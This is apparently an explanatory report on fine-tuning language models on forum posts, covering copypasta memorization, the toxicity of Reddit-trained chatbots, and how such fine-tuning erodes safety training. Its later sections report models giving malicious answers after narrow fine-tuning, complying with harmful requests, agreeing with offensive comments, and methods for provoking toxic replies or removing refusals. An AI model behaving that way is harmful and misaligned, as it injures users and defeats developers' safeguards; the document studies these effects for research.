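Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how the number of copies in the training data affects how often a model writes a passage. They used base models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, trained on web pages. They generated text without a prompt, mostly by random sampling, and counted exact copies of 100-character sequences from the training data. They then scaled the counts to what they would be if the output were as large as the training data. A model that had memorised its data perfectly would then write each sequence as often as it appeared in the data, an amplification ratio of 1.

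The models wrote repeated sequences far less often than the data contained them, even though a sequence with ten copies in the data came out about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If the ten-copy sequence appeared fewer than ten times in the output, the single-copy sequence appeared fewer than 0.01 times on average. The ratio of output copies to data copies was therefore below 1 for both, and about 100 times lower for the single-copy sequence.

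However, repetition changes which copypasta the model writes. If members pasted one rant ten times and another once, the model would, at these rates, write the first 1,000 times as often as the second. The forum's favourite copypasta would make up nearly all of the copypasta in the output, even if the model wrote less copypasta overall than the forum did.

Kandpal and colleagues left the cause of the steep increase to future work. A likely reason is that small gains on each token multiply over a whole passage. If extra copies raise the probability of each token in a 20-token slogan from 0.5 to 0.7, the whole slogan becomes about 840 times (1.4^20) as likely. Once the model is nearly certain of every token after the opening, more copies can only make it start the slogan more often, and the training loss pushes that frequency towards the rate at which members themselves use the slogan.

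Sampling settings that favour likely tokens produced more copies, which fits the effect of a low temperature on fixed formulas. Doubling the number of passes through the training data roughly tripled the number of copies at every level of repetition. If a rant came out at a tenth of its corpus rate after one pass, the same trend would bring it to 0.9 times that rate after four passes and 2.7 times after eight. The loss penalises a model for going above the corpus rate, so the trend probably levels off before eight passes.

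*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for a rough ratio between how much of a model's output and how much of its training data consists of long repeated passages. The training data was C4, a collection of 360 million web documents in which one 61-word sentence appears more than 61,000 times. About 7.2% of C4's tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens that also appeared elsewhere in the collection. The researchers trained a base model with 1.5 billion weights on one pass through C4, then had it generate 100,000 texts without a prompt, sampling each token from the 50 most likely. In that output, 1.9% of tokens belonged to a 50-token passage copied from C4.

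The copied share of the model's output, 1.9%, is about 0.27 times the repeated share of C4, 7.2%. The true ratio for repeated text is probably a little lower, because some of the copied passages may have appeared only once in C4, but counting near-copies would raise it. A second pass through the training data lowered the copied share to 1.6%, so more training does not always lead to more copying.

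### When the thread already contains the opening

A forum model is usually prompted with a thread, which may already contain part of a copypasta. When Lee and colleagues prompted their model with the first 32 tokens of training texts that had near-duplicates, it continued them almost word for word over 40% of the time.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested this more systematically with the GPT-Neo family, open base models trained on the Pile, 825 gigabytes of mixed text. They gave each model the opening of a passage from the Pile, always took the most likely next token, and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. They deliberately over-represented passages with many copies in the Pile.

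A model with 1.3 billion weights completed 40% of the passages. A GPT-2 model of similar size, which had trained on different text, completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and common phrases that any model could guess. Three things made copying more likely:

- **Model size.** A model ten times as large completed about 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- **Repetition.** Models rarely completed passages with only a few copies, and the share rose steadily with the number of copies, up to about 900.
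- **Prompt length.** GPT-J, the model Kilcher later fine-tuned on /pol/, completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token opening and 65% after a 450-token one.

None of these figures shows amplification. If an opening always leads to the same continuation in the corpus, a faithful model should complete it that way 100% of the time, so 65% is below the corpus rate. Always choosing the most likely token would cause amplification, however. If members use a slogan 51% of the time after a given phrase, the model would use it every time.

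### Small corpora and several passes

These experiments trained models from scratch on general web text. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes through a much smaller corpus, so the model trains on each copy of a slogan several times.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) controlled the number of copies directly. They used LoRA to fine-tune four models with one or two billion weights on about 83,000 examples. These included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1 to 50 times. After three passes over the data, they gave each model the text that had come before an address or number in training and checked whether the most likely continuation contained it.

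The Llama model produced 16% of the items that had appeared five times, 64% of those that had appeared ten times and 95% of those that had appeared 20 times. Gemma 2, a Google model, produced 88% at ten copies, while the newer Gemma 3 produced almost none at ten copies and 62% at 50. Ten copies are only about 0.01% of the examples. A small model could therefore easily learn a copypasta that members paste a few dozen times, though a long rant may be harder to learn than a phone number.

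Sampling at temperature 1 gave broadly similar results, but Noor and colleagues counted an item as recovered if it appeared in any of ten attempts. A recovery rate of 50% could therefore mean a chance of only about 7% per attempt. The text before each item in the training data was also always followed by that item, so the experiment can show how quickly models learn repeated text but not whether they overuse it.

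The number of copies multiplied by the number of training passes seems to be a useful guide to how much a model memorises. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes continued training on 200 documents, each appearing once per pass. After six passes, models with 1 to 13 billion weights had memorised fewer than 1% of the documents on average, but two Llama models with 70 billion weights had memorised 47% and 67%. The largest models could therefore memorise a forum's long posts even if each was posted only once.

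The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also matters. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the best learning rate for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems was ten times lower with 100,000 examples than with 5,000. A developer who reuses the learning rate from a small subreddit on a large one may be setting it higher than necessary, though mathematics problems are a poor guide to copypasta.

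LoRA may limit copying. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorization rose with the width of the matrices LoRA adds, but by less and less as they got wider. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT-2 models of four sizes and found that LoRA increased memorization mainly in the larger ones. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that an eight-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA on ChatDoctor, a medical dataset, generated fewer than five outputs that closely resembled a training example. This seems to conflict with the results of Noor and colleagues, who also used LoRA, but the medical dataset may have contained few passages that were repeated many times.

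Edited copies of a text also reinforce each other. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted 100 artificial passages of about 100 tokens into 100 books, ten times each, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-weight model on the books for one pass. They tested how well the model's loss distinguished these passages from similar ones it had never seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

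| Copies of the passage in the books | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten copies, with 32 tokens changed in each version | 0.68 |
| Ten copies, with 4 tokens changed in each version | 0.87 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |

(One of the ten was always the original passage.) Small edits therefore hardly reduce memorization. A model can memorize a copypasta that members adapt for each new target almost as well as one they paste unchanged, and it may write versions that no member posted.

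### Six forums and a flood of bans

The most suggestive result on forum posts comes from Wald and Pfahler, who fine-tuned GPT-Neo 1.3B for two passes on each of six datasets, four from Reddit and two from religious forums. The WallStreetBets data covers two months of posts on a subreddit about share trading. NoNewNormal was a subreddit that opposed pandemic measures and that Reddit later banned. The COVID dataset contains posts from across Reddit that mention the disease.

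The researchers wrote six short templates, such as "What do you think about XYZ?", and filled them with words for 15 social groups to make 266 prompts. Each model wrote 50 replies to each prompt, or 13,300 replies, which the researchers scored with a classifier called Detoxify. The last column averages their figures for the 15 groups.

| Model | Training pairs (millions) | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
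| GPT-Neo before fine-tuning | – | 0.06 |
| ChristianChat | 2.4 | 0.06 |
| Ummah (a Muslim forum) | 1.9 | 0.08 |
| COVID | 2.8 | 0.14 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| NoNewNormal | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| WallStreetBets | 1.9 | 0.40 |

Nearly every reply from the WallStreetBets model contained abusive language or was about banning a user. The model also produced 18 of the 20 most toxic replies in the experiment. It seems to generate little besides the forum's most repeated text.

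However, Wald and Pfahler didn't report how often members of WallStreetBets wrote such things, so nobody can calculate a ratio from the results. They were comparing how each model treated different social groups, which didn't require the forum's rate. They also don't say whether the messages about bans were automated notices or members' demands. If a moderation program had replied to thousands of posts, each notice could have become a training pair with the same weight as a member's reply.

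The prompts make the result harder to interpret because a bare question about a social group is an unusual post for a forum about trading. If real posts like that mostly drew abuse and ban notices, a faithful model would reply in the same way, but if members usually ignored or answered them, the model was exaggerating. The settings also required each reply to be 25 to 50 words long, which ruled out one-word answers, and blocked any three-token sequence from repeating within a reply, which ruled out chants.

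In earlier attempts, models trained for more than two passes over the data tended to ignore the prompt and write only about the forum's favourite themes. An overall count could miss this kind of exaggeration, because a model might write a slogan as often as members do but put it in threads where no member would post it.

### Output frequency over corpus frequency

A slogan that a forum's members often repeat should also appear often in the model's replies. If it appears in every tenth reply from both the members and the model, the model is not overusing it.

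A researcher can test this by calculating a separate amplification ratio for each phrase, using held-out threads and a temperature of 1. The model would be exaggerating a slogan with a ratio of 3, however popular the slogan is, and underusing one with a ratio of 0.3, even if it still stands out to a reader.

Several details could spoil the test:

- The phrases should come from the training posts. Choosing the ones that stand out in the model's output would select for those it happened to overuse.
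- The held-out threads should cover the same period as the training threads. Copypasta goes out of fashion, so a model that learned a rant from June would seem to exaggerate it when compared with threads from December.
- The same rule for near-copies should apply to both sets. A rule that accepts only exact matches would miss a model's slightly altered versions and make the ratio too low.
- Single phrases are rare, so the sample has to be much larger than for a whole register. If a phrase appears in 10 of 10,000 members' replies and 20 of 10,000 model replies, the ratio is 2, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Copypasta also comes in bursts, so ten uses in a single thread are much weaker evidence than ten uses in ten threads.

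The starting model should answer the same prompts too. None of the experiments above combines these steps. The forum study didn't count copies, and the studies that counted them reliably used text from other sources.

### Removing the copies

If the test shows that a model overuses repeated text, the simplest remedy is to remove extra copies before training. Lee and colleagues trained two more models on versions of C4 without duplicates, and these copied 50-token passages about ten times less often. For one of the models, they deleted any repeated passage of at least 50 tokens. Kandpal and colleagues found that this model produced 68,000 distinct long sequences from the training data, compared with 1.4 million for the model trained on the original C4.

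Forum posts are often too short for the 50-token rule. Lee and colleagues also tried it on a dataset of single news sentences, 90% of which were shorter than 50 tokens, and it removed about an eighth as much as a method that looks for near-copies. On a forum, the rule would miss one-line slogans.

The method for near-copies, MinHash, compares the sets of five-word runs in two texts. If s is the share of all their runs that the two texts have in common, the method flags them as a possible match with probability

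1 − (1 − s^20)^450

A 100-word copypasta has 96 five-word runs. If a member changes one word in the middle, the two versions share 91 of 101 distinct runs, so s is 0.90 and the method will almost certainly flag them. If the member changes four words spread across the text, the versions share 76 of 116 runs, s is 0.66, and the probability falls to about 9%, even though 96% of the words are the same. Looser settings would catch more of these copies but also flag more posts that merely resemble each other.

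Deduplication can miss copies of very common text, which is the text a developer would most want to control. Carlini and colleagues found that deduplication reduced memorization of passages with up to about 100 copies in the original data but not of those with more, probably because some copies remained.

Fewer training passes should also reduce copying, but the model would then learn less of the forum's other habits. They may also do little to reduce copying of the most repeated text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that a lot of memorization happens early in training, although it studied models trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned ones.

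Another approach is to leave some tokens out of the loss, as *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) proposes, so that the model never learns them directly and has to guess them. The method leaves out the same tokens each time a passage appears, because if the choice were random, the model would eventually learn every token from one copy or another.

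In one example, the model gives each learned token a probability of 99.9% and each skipped token 95%. If training skips one token in three, the chance of reproducing a 16-token text falls from 98% to 75%. The table gives the results for other lengths.

| Length of text | Ordinary loss | Loss that skips one token in three |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 99% | 87% |
| 16 tokens | 98% | 75% |
| 100 tokens | 90% | 17% |

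Skipping some tokens during training works well against long copypasta but hardly at all against short slogans. It doesn't change the rate of a slur, which the model still learns from every sentence where training doesn't skip it. The evidence for long texts is strong. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a standard model with 8 billion weights almost fully reproduced most test passages after 128 exposures. Models that skipped 2% of tokens scored below 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale of overlap and did no worse on general benchmarks. *Apertus* (2025) reports the same protection in models with 8 and 70 billion weights. These models all saw the passages during their original training, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning on a forum.

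Noor and colleagues eliminated all the copying they tested for by limiting the influence of each example and adding random noise during training, but this lowered the Llama model's accuracy on a language-understanding test from 79% to 47%. The method may still not prevent a model from repeating copypasta that appears thousands of times in its training data, because it limits the influence of each copy separately.

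A developer can treat automated notices differently from copypasta, since few people would miss them. Deleting everything posted by known moderation accounts is more reliable than searching for similar text. The developer has to do this before removing usernames, a step Wald and Pfahler took for privacy.

Members choose to paste copypasta, so removing the copies removes part of how the community talks. Suppose members paste a rant 500 times and the developer keeps one copy. Models rarely reproduce text they have seen once, so the rant would almost disappear from the output, while members' replies in the held-out threads would still contain it at the old rate. Even with 50 copies, the rant might still be too rare in the output, since a tenfold cut in the copies can reduce the output by much more than tenfold. It would be safer to leave members' copypasta in the corpus at first, calculate its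 ratio, and remove copies only if the ratio is well above 1.

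## What chatbots trained on Reddit threads showed

Between 2019 and 2022, Microsoft, Google and Facebook trained open-domain chatbots on hundreds of millions of social media replies. The developers wanted the chatbots to talk about any subject, not to imitate one community. But the chatbots learned from the same kind of example as a model fine-tuned on a subreddit (a thread followed by a member's reply), and they had none of the safety training that later assistants received. They are the largest past trial of learning from forum replies, and researchers compared some of their output with people's.

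### Three chatbots and their filters

*DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft chatbot made by training GPT-2 further on 147 million Reddit exchanges from 2005 to 2017, slightly more than the number of posts in GPT-4chan's corpus. The researchers removed about 1% of replies for being bland. They also removed replies that contained phrases from a large blocklist and left out many subreddits that were likely to be offensive. Even so, they withheld the code that generates replies because of "occasional toxic outputs" and warned that the model might agree with offensive claims.

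*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, trained on 867 million pairs of context and reply from public social media conversations. The researchers used a commercial classifier to remove messages that might be offensive. They also removed any message repeated more than 100 times, which would have caught much copypasta. Every reply beneath a removed message was removed too, so the training data contained few examples of how people answer offensive comments.

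In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) first trained Facebook's BlenderBot on 1.5 billion Reddit comments. They filtered out known bots, links, deleted comments and very short or long ones, but had no rule against offensive comments. They then fine-tuned the model on four much smaller sets of conversations between paid workers, whom they had told not to use toxic or biased language.

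### The same threads, answered by people and by a model

Roller and colleagues came close to measuring an amplification ratio under matched prompts. They prompted a 90-million-weight BlenderBot with held-out Reddit threads and compared its replies with the replies people had written. They repeated this with held-out conversations from ConvAI2, one of the four polite datasets. The table shows the share of replies that contained a word on a list of unsafe words and the share that a safety classifier marked as unsafe.

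| Replies written by | Reddit threads, word list | Reddit threads, classifier | Polite conversations, word list | Polite conversations, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.9% | 18.5% | 0.32% | 3.8% |
| Model trained on Reddit only | 4.4% | 17.8% | 0.10% | 12.1% |
| Model after polite fine-tuning | 0.6% | 9.5% | 0.05% | 1.6% |

On Reddit threads, the Reddit-trained model's ratio is 0.96 by the classifier, which nearly matches Reddit itself, but 0.34 by the word list. The model seems to have reproduced Reddit's hostility with fewer of its swear words. Part of the reason may be the method of generating replies. Roller and colleagues used beam search, which favours common words, in other tests of this model. If they also used it here, 0.96 is surprisingly high, since beam search cut offensive language at least eightfold in the Twitter models of Henderson and colleagues. The classifier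 may therefore have flagged some replies by mistake.

In the polite conversations, the same model produced 3.2 times as many unsafe replies as people did. The model was probably reproducing patterns it had learned from Reddit in conversations where people behave better, as in the earlier example of the partly trained model on a mild religious forum. Without knowing how it was trained, a reader could mistake this for amplification.

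Polite fine-tuning cut the share of replies the classifier labeled unsafe by a factor of nearly eight in polite conversations, but only by about half on Reddit threads. The model had learned to be polite mainly in conversations like the polite ones it had seen.

### Who answers an offensive comment

In *Just Say No* (2021), Baheti, Sap and colleagues found a large difference in how Reddit users answer offensive and inoffensive comments. The replies to a comment may not reflect what its readers thought, though, because people don't answer every comment they read. The researchers collected 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019, half of them chosen because a classifier had marked the last comment as offensive. DialoGPT and GPT-3 each added a reply to every thread. Five paid workers then judged whether each message was offensive and whether it agreed with the messages before it.

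People's replies agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of safe ones. An automated analysis of five million other threads found the same threefold difference. The workers also judged 91% of the replies that agreed with an offensive comment to be offensive.

Baheti and colleagues suggest that Reddit users hesitate to engage with an offensive comment unless they agree with it. Suppose that 130 of every 1,000 readers agree with a comment, whether it is offensive or not. If all readers are equally likely to reply to a safe comment, 13% of the replies will agree. If readers who disagree with an offensive comment, or don't care, reply to it only a fifth as often as those who agree, the agreeing share is

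130 / (130 + 870/5) = 43%

A model that copies these replies perfectly will agree with offensive comments 43% of the time, which matches the rate in the replies but is 3.3 times the rate among readers. A chatbot also has to answer every message, so it will sometimes agree with offensive messages that most people would have ignored.

Baheti and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and another is plausible. Half of their threads came from subreddits known for offensive posts, where members may share the views in an offensive comment. Agreement would then be common even if everyone were equally willing to reply. Either way, the model learns the pattern in the replies.

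DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both nearly twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one, while people were about three times as likely. The models reproduced the difference in a weaker form, which is evidence against amplification.

A second test compared replies to threads that ended in an offensive comment. The table gives the share of each kind of reply that classifiers marked as offensive or agreeing, and the share that contained a word or phrase from a list of profanities.

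| Replies written by | Offensive | Agreeing | Profane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 29.8% | 21.0% | 16.6% |
| DialoGPT | 29.6% | 13.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3 | 41.0% | 18.6% | 26.6% |
| BlenderBot | 19.6% | 24.2% | 7.8% |

DialoGPT gives offensive replies about as often as people do (a ratio of 0.99) but profane replies about a third as often. With 500 replies from the model and 500 from people, sampling error gives the offensive ratio a range of about 0.8 to 1.2. The Reddit-trained BlenderBot shows the same pattern. DialoGPT's developers had filtered its training data by removing replies that contained listed phrases, which evidently changed the model's vocabulary more than its offensiveness. Baheti and colleagues found that its offensive replies were often personal attacks without a swear word.

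However, this near-perfect match is uncertain. The Reddit users' replies came from a different set of 500 threads, and the offensiveness classifier was much less accurate on DialoGPT's replies than on GPT-3's. Two human judges found 26% of DialoGPT's replies offensive in a sample of 250 threads. The paid workers in the first test set a higher bar for calling a reply offensive, and marked only 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies. Even if all 179 were in the 1,000 threads chosen for an offensive last comment, only 18% of the replies in those threads would have been marked offensive. DialoGPT's true ratio could therefore be well below 1, but this evidence doesn't suggest that it is well above 1.

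GPT-3 has the clearest excess in the table, with a ratio of about 1.4, but Baheti and colleagues only gave it a prompt saying that a Reddit conversation followed, rather than training it on Reddit threads. Its replies also averaged 24 words, compared with 13 for people and 9 for DialoGPT, so each reply was more likely to include something offensive.

BlenderBot wrote fewer offensive replies than people but agreed with offensive comments more often. Human judges also found it the least offensive and most agreeable of the models they rated. It often began with a phrase such as "I know right?", which is friendly in most conversations but endorses an insult when it follows one. Baheti and colleagues saw the same side effect when they fine-tuned DialoGPT only on replies that a classifier had marked as safe. Its share of offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but its agreement rose from 13.8%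 to 18.4%. When they fine-tuned it on replies that were both safe and neutral, agreement fell to 9.0% and the offensive share was 18.2%. A developer who measured only offensive language would miss that the first of these models had become more likely to agree with other people's offensive comments.

### Toxic replies to harmless messages

The tests so far cover how a chatbot responds to typical or offensive threads. *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022) also measured how often chatbots answer a harmless message with a toxic one. The researchers sent two chatbots a million comments each from /pol/ and four subreddits. One was the 90-million-weight BlenderBot, after it had been fine-tuned to be polite. The other, TwitterBot, had also trained on Reddit, but its developers then fine-tuned it on tweets. The researchers counted a message as toxic if its Perspective score was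 0.5 or above.

They report that in 5.2% of the exchanges between /pol/ messages and BlenderBot, a non-toxic message got a toxic reply. That percentage is a share of all exchanges, including those that began with a toxic message. The chance of a toxic reply to each type of message is the number of toxic replies to that type divided by the number of messages of that type.

| Source of messages | Chatbot | Toxic replies to non-toxic messages | Toxic replies to toxic messages |
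|---|---|---|---|
| /pol/ | BlenderBot | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| /pol/ | TwitterBot | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| r/politics | BlenderBot | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| r/politics | TwitterBot | 1.7% | 13.1% |

Both chatbots were more likely to reply toxically to toxic messages than to non-toxic ones. Even so, about 62% of BlenderBot's toxic replies on /pol/ followed non-toxic messages, partly because 72% of the messages were non-toxic.

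A message that scores below 0.5 can still be harmful, because it can express prejudice without rude words. The non-toxic messages that drew toxic replies from BlenderBot were mostly about race, gender and politics. Many were questions, including generic ones about what a named person or group had meant by something. Si and colleagues think a rare name in a generic question may lead the model to produce nearly random words, some of them toxic. If so, these replies are errors on unfamiliar input and are weak evidence of what the model learned from Reddit's members.

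Both chatbots' replies were toxic far less often than the Reddit comments they answered. On r/politics, 16% of those comments were toxic, compared with 2.0% of BlenderBot's replies and 3.6% of TwitterBot's. These rates don't give a fair measure of amplification, because the comments are not people's replies to the same messages. Both chatbots also used beam search and had been trained further on other text, which may have affected their rates. Still, the low rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that training on Reddit makes a chatbot more toxic than Reddit.

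Si and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the non-toxic messages that had drawn toxic replies, so that it would write more like them. The new messages drew toxic replies from TwitterBot 23.5% of the time, over six times its rate for ordinary non-toxic messages from /pol/. The same method drew toxic replies from DialoGPT 8.3% of the time and from the 90-million-weight BlenderBot only 2.7% of the time, which was below BlenderBot's rate for ordinary /pol/ messages. The same chatbot can therefore look much more toxic to someone searching for bad replies than to someone using it normally.

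### The worst of 25 outputs

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts*, which became a common test of toxic output and whose results are easy to misread as evidence of amplification. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each of four toxicity levels, and cut each sentence in half. Five language models then continued each first half 25 times. The main measure is the share of first halves for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or above on Perspective.

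For GPT-2, the share was 88% for toxic openings and 48% for non-toxic ones. The other four models scored between 44% and 60% on non-toxic openings. These figures don't mean that about half of a model's continuations were toxic. If each continuation has a chance p of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is

1 − (1 − p)^25

| Chance that one output is toxic | Chance of at least one toxic output in 25 |
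|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| 3% | 53% |
| 8% | 88% |
| 16% | 99% |

If 8% of a forum's replies are abusive, a random sample of 25 will include at least one abusive reply 88% of the time. A model that copied the forum exactly would also score 88%, and one that wrote abuse twice as often would score 99%. The measure hardly distinguishes copying from doubling once abuse is common. It is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model will ever write something abusive, but not for estimating an amplification ratio.

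The average rate also can't be calculated from the score using the formula. GPT-2's 48% would correspond to a 2.6% chance per continuation if every non-toxic opening were equally risky. But if 48% of the openings always led to toxic text and the rest never did, the average chance would be 48%. Any average between those two figures is consistent with the measured score.

The real second halves of the sentences can't serve as a human baseline either. Gehman and colleagues chose the sentences by their overall toxicity and deliberately looked for toxic ones, so many of the second halves are toxic only because of this selection.

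Gehman and colleagues also trained GPT-2 further on toxic or non-toxic documents from a set of about 150,000 web pages, then measured how often at least one of 25 outputs was toxic.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| After non-toxic documents | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| After toxic documents | 93% | 77% | 96% |

With no prompt, every output starts from the same point, so here the formula does give the rate per output. The rate was about 1.6% for the original model, 0.4% after further training on non-toxic documents and 10% after further training on toxic ones. The roughly sixfold increase after toxic training is strong evidence that the corpus matters, but it doesn't show that the model exaggerated the corpus. The 10% rate doesn't show that the model softened it either, because the outputs were at most 20 tokens long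 and a toxic web page may contain many civil sentences.

The model trained on non-toxic documents still produced a toxic continuation for 59% of the toxic openings. Like BlenderBot on Reddit threads, it was much milder than before but still tended to match the tone of hostile text.

### Stereotypes about particular groups

A chatbot could write abuse as often as Reddit users do but direct it at different groups. In *RedditBias*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) tested which stereotypes DialoGPT gives a high probability. They searched Reddit for comments that linked a group to a negative stereotype, such as greed or terrorism, and had people mark the ones that expressed prejudice. They then replaced the group's name with that of a dominant group, such as changing "Jews" to "Christians", and compared the model's perplexity on the two versions. Perplexity measures how poorly a model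 predicts a text, so lower perplexity on the original means that DialoGPT predicts the stereotype better when it is about the original group.

Barikeri and colleagues made five comparisons: Jews with Christians, Muslims with Christians, black with white people, women with men, and gay with straight people. DialoGPT showed a statistically significant bias in two of them, and the researchers conclude that it is biased with respect to religious groups.

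This test doesn't measure amplification, because it doesn't account for how often Reddit users apply each stereotype to each group. A model that rates greed as more likely in a sentence about Jews may have learned exactly how often people wrote such sentences. The test also favors the original comments, since people wrote them and the other versions are edits that may read awkwardly. Some of the originals may also have been in DialoGPT's training data. Even with those advantages, only two of the five comparisons were significant.

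### Safer chatbots, and what later assistants changed

Facebook's researchers tried several ways to make BlenderBot safer. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), they paid workers to provoke chatbots into offensive replies in 14-turn conversations. About 40% of the 78,874 messages in these 5,784 conversations were offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of the offensive ones. If the chatbots wrote half of all messages, about 27% of their replies were offensive. The judges found roughly the same share for DialoGPT in offensive Reddit threads, but these workers were deliberately provoking the chatbots.

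Xu and colleagues used these conversations to train a better classifier. When it flagged a message from either side, the chatbot gave a fixed non-committal reply or proposed one of 1,087 safe topics. This makes the chatbot less engaging when the classifier often flags harmless messages. A second method used the classifier to find unsafe target replies in the training data and replaced them with safe ones, so the finished chatbot needed no separate classifier. Xu and colleagues report that their new methods were safer than existing models and about as engaging.

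They also considered removing offensive text before training, either reply by reply or by dropping every author with more than 12% of posts flagged. They argue that this must cover the original training data as well as the fine-tuning data, because a model can still use offensive language it learned earlier. A model trained on cleaned data may also respond badly to hostile messages, since models often copy their input and it will have seen no examples of a good response. So deleting a forum's abusive posts before fine-tuning on it won't guarantee a polite model.

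Later assistants added safety training, which does more than BlenderBot's polite fine-tuning, but its effect also seems to depend on context. In 2025 experiments by Nudo and colleagues, for example, Google's models wrote more toxic replies than people did, but only when given a user's tweets. Models without safety training don't necessarily write replies that are as toxic as people's either, since toxicity scores still helped Pagan and colleagues tell base models' replies from human ones.

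BlenderBot's results suggest that if an assistant keeps some of its politeness after fine-tuning on a forum, it will be most polite in friendly conversations and least polite in hostile threads. A developer who tests the model with a few friendly questions could therefore greatly underestimate how much abuse it will write on the forum.

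## Whether forum fine-tuning undoes safety training beyond the forum's style

A chat model fine-tuned on a hostile forum will probably start to sneer and swear, which may be what its developer wanted. The same training can change other things too, and it helps to separate four effects:

- weaker refusals, where the model complies with harmful requests that it used to turn down
- broad harm, where it gives malicious or dangerous answers to ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored
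- a changed manner, where it swears or insults but is no more willing to help anyone do harm
- lower competence, where it reasons or reads less well

Fine-tuning can make a model malicious without making it comply with harmful requests, and the reverse is also possible. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned some models to write insecure code and others to stop refusing harmful requests. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests but gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, so a developer who tested only refusals would have judged them safe. The models trained not to refuse complied with harmful requests but did not become malicious in general.

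Most experiments on whether fine-tuning undoes safety training used text other than forum posts. Older chatbots trained on Reddit can't show whether forum posts have this effect, because they had little safety training to lose.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, and several later studies found the same.

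One likely reason is that ordinary training data shows the model answering every request. Forum posts do the same, since a member who doesn't want to answer a thread doesn't post. Fine-tuning on these posts gives the model thousands of examples of replying and hardly any of declining.

*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* fine-tuned each of six small chat models with LoRA for a single pass through Dolly, a set of 15,000 general questions and instructions with no deliberately toxic content. Each model then continued 2,400 prompts, 1,000 of them picked for severe toxicity, and the researchers counted the continuations that a hate-speech classifier marked as toxic.

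| Model | Base model | Developer's chat version | Chat version after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | Not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

A short fine-tuning run on harmless data reversed almost 90% of the reduction the developers had achieved in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2B ended up well above its base model, and Llama-2-7B hardly changed.

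The researchers suggest two explanations. The models may forget their safety training and drift back towards the base model's rate, or they may learn a new rate from the new data, in which case different models should end up with similar rates. After fine-tuning on Dolly, all six models had rates between 5.8% and 8.8%, which fits the second explanation. But the base models' rates were also similar, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

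The same study looked at 12 popular models that independent developers had fine-tuned from these chat models. Eight were more toxic than the models they came from, and four were slightly less so. Three of the increases were large, including one from 3.5% to 10.0% in a variant of Phi-3-mini. A variant of Llama-3.1-8B tuned for German wrote fewer toxic continuations of the most toxic prompts, and one tuned for Chinese wrote more.

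A developer altered Gemma-2-2B to make it refuse less. The change in compliance was supposedly large, but the altered model's output was toxic 0.8% of the time, barely more than the original's 0.6%. A low toxicity rate is therefore poor evidence that a forum-tuned model still refuses harmful requests.

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, came closer to forum fine-tuning, because they trained four small chat models on real posts from Twitter/X. The training used the posts as plain text, followed by 5,000 general instruction examples for each model. They compared short, viral tweets (under 30 tokens, with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes) with long tweets that nobody had reacted to. Each of these two sets had about 1.2 million tokens, or at least 40,000 short tweets, which is the size of a small subreddit. They also compared tweets that GPT-4o-mini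 classed as sensational or clickbait with better ones.

The table shows how readily Llama 3 8B followed harmful instructions from a test called AdvBench, on a risk scale from 0 to 100.

| Training text | Tweets chosen by popularity and length | Tweets chosen by content |
|---|---|---|
| No tweets | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| Only the better tweets | 68.0 | 83.8 |
| Only the junk tweets | 88.8 | 84.4 |

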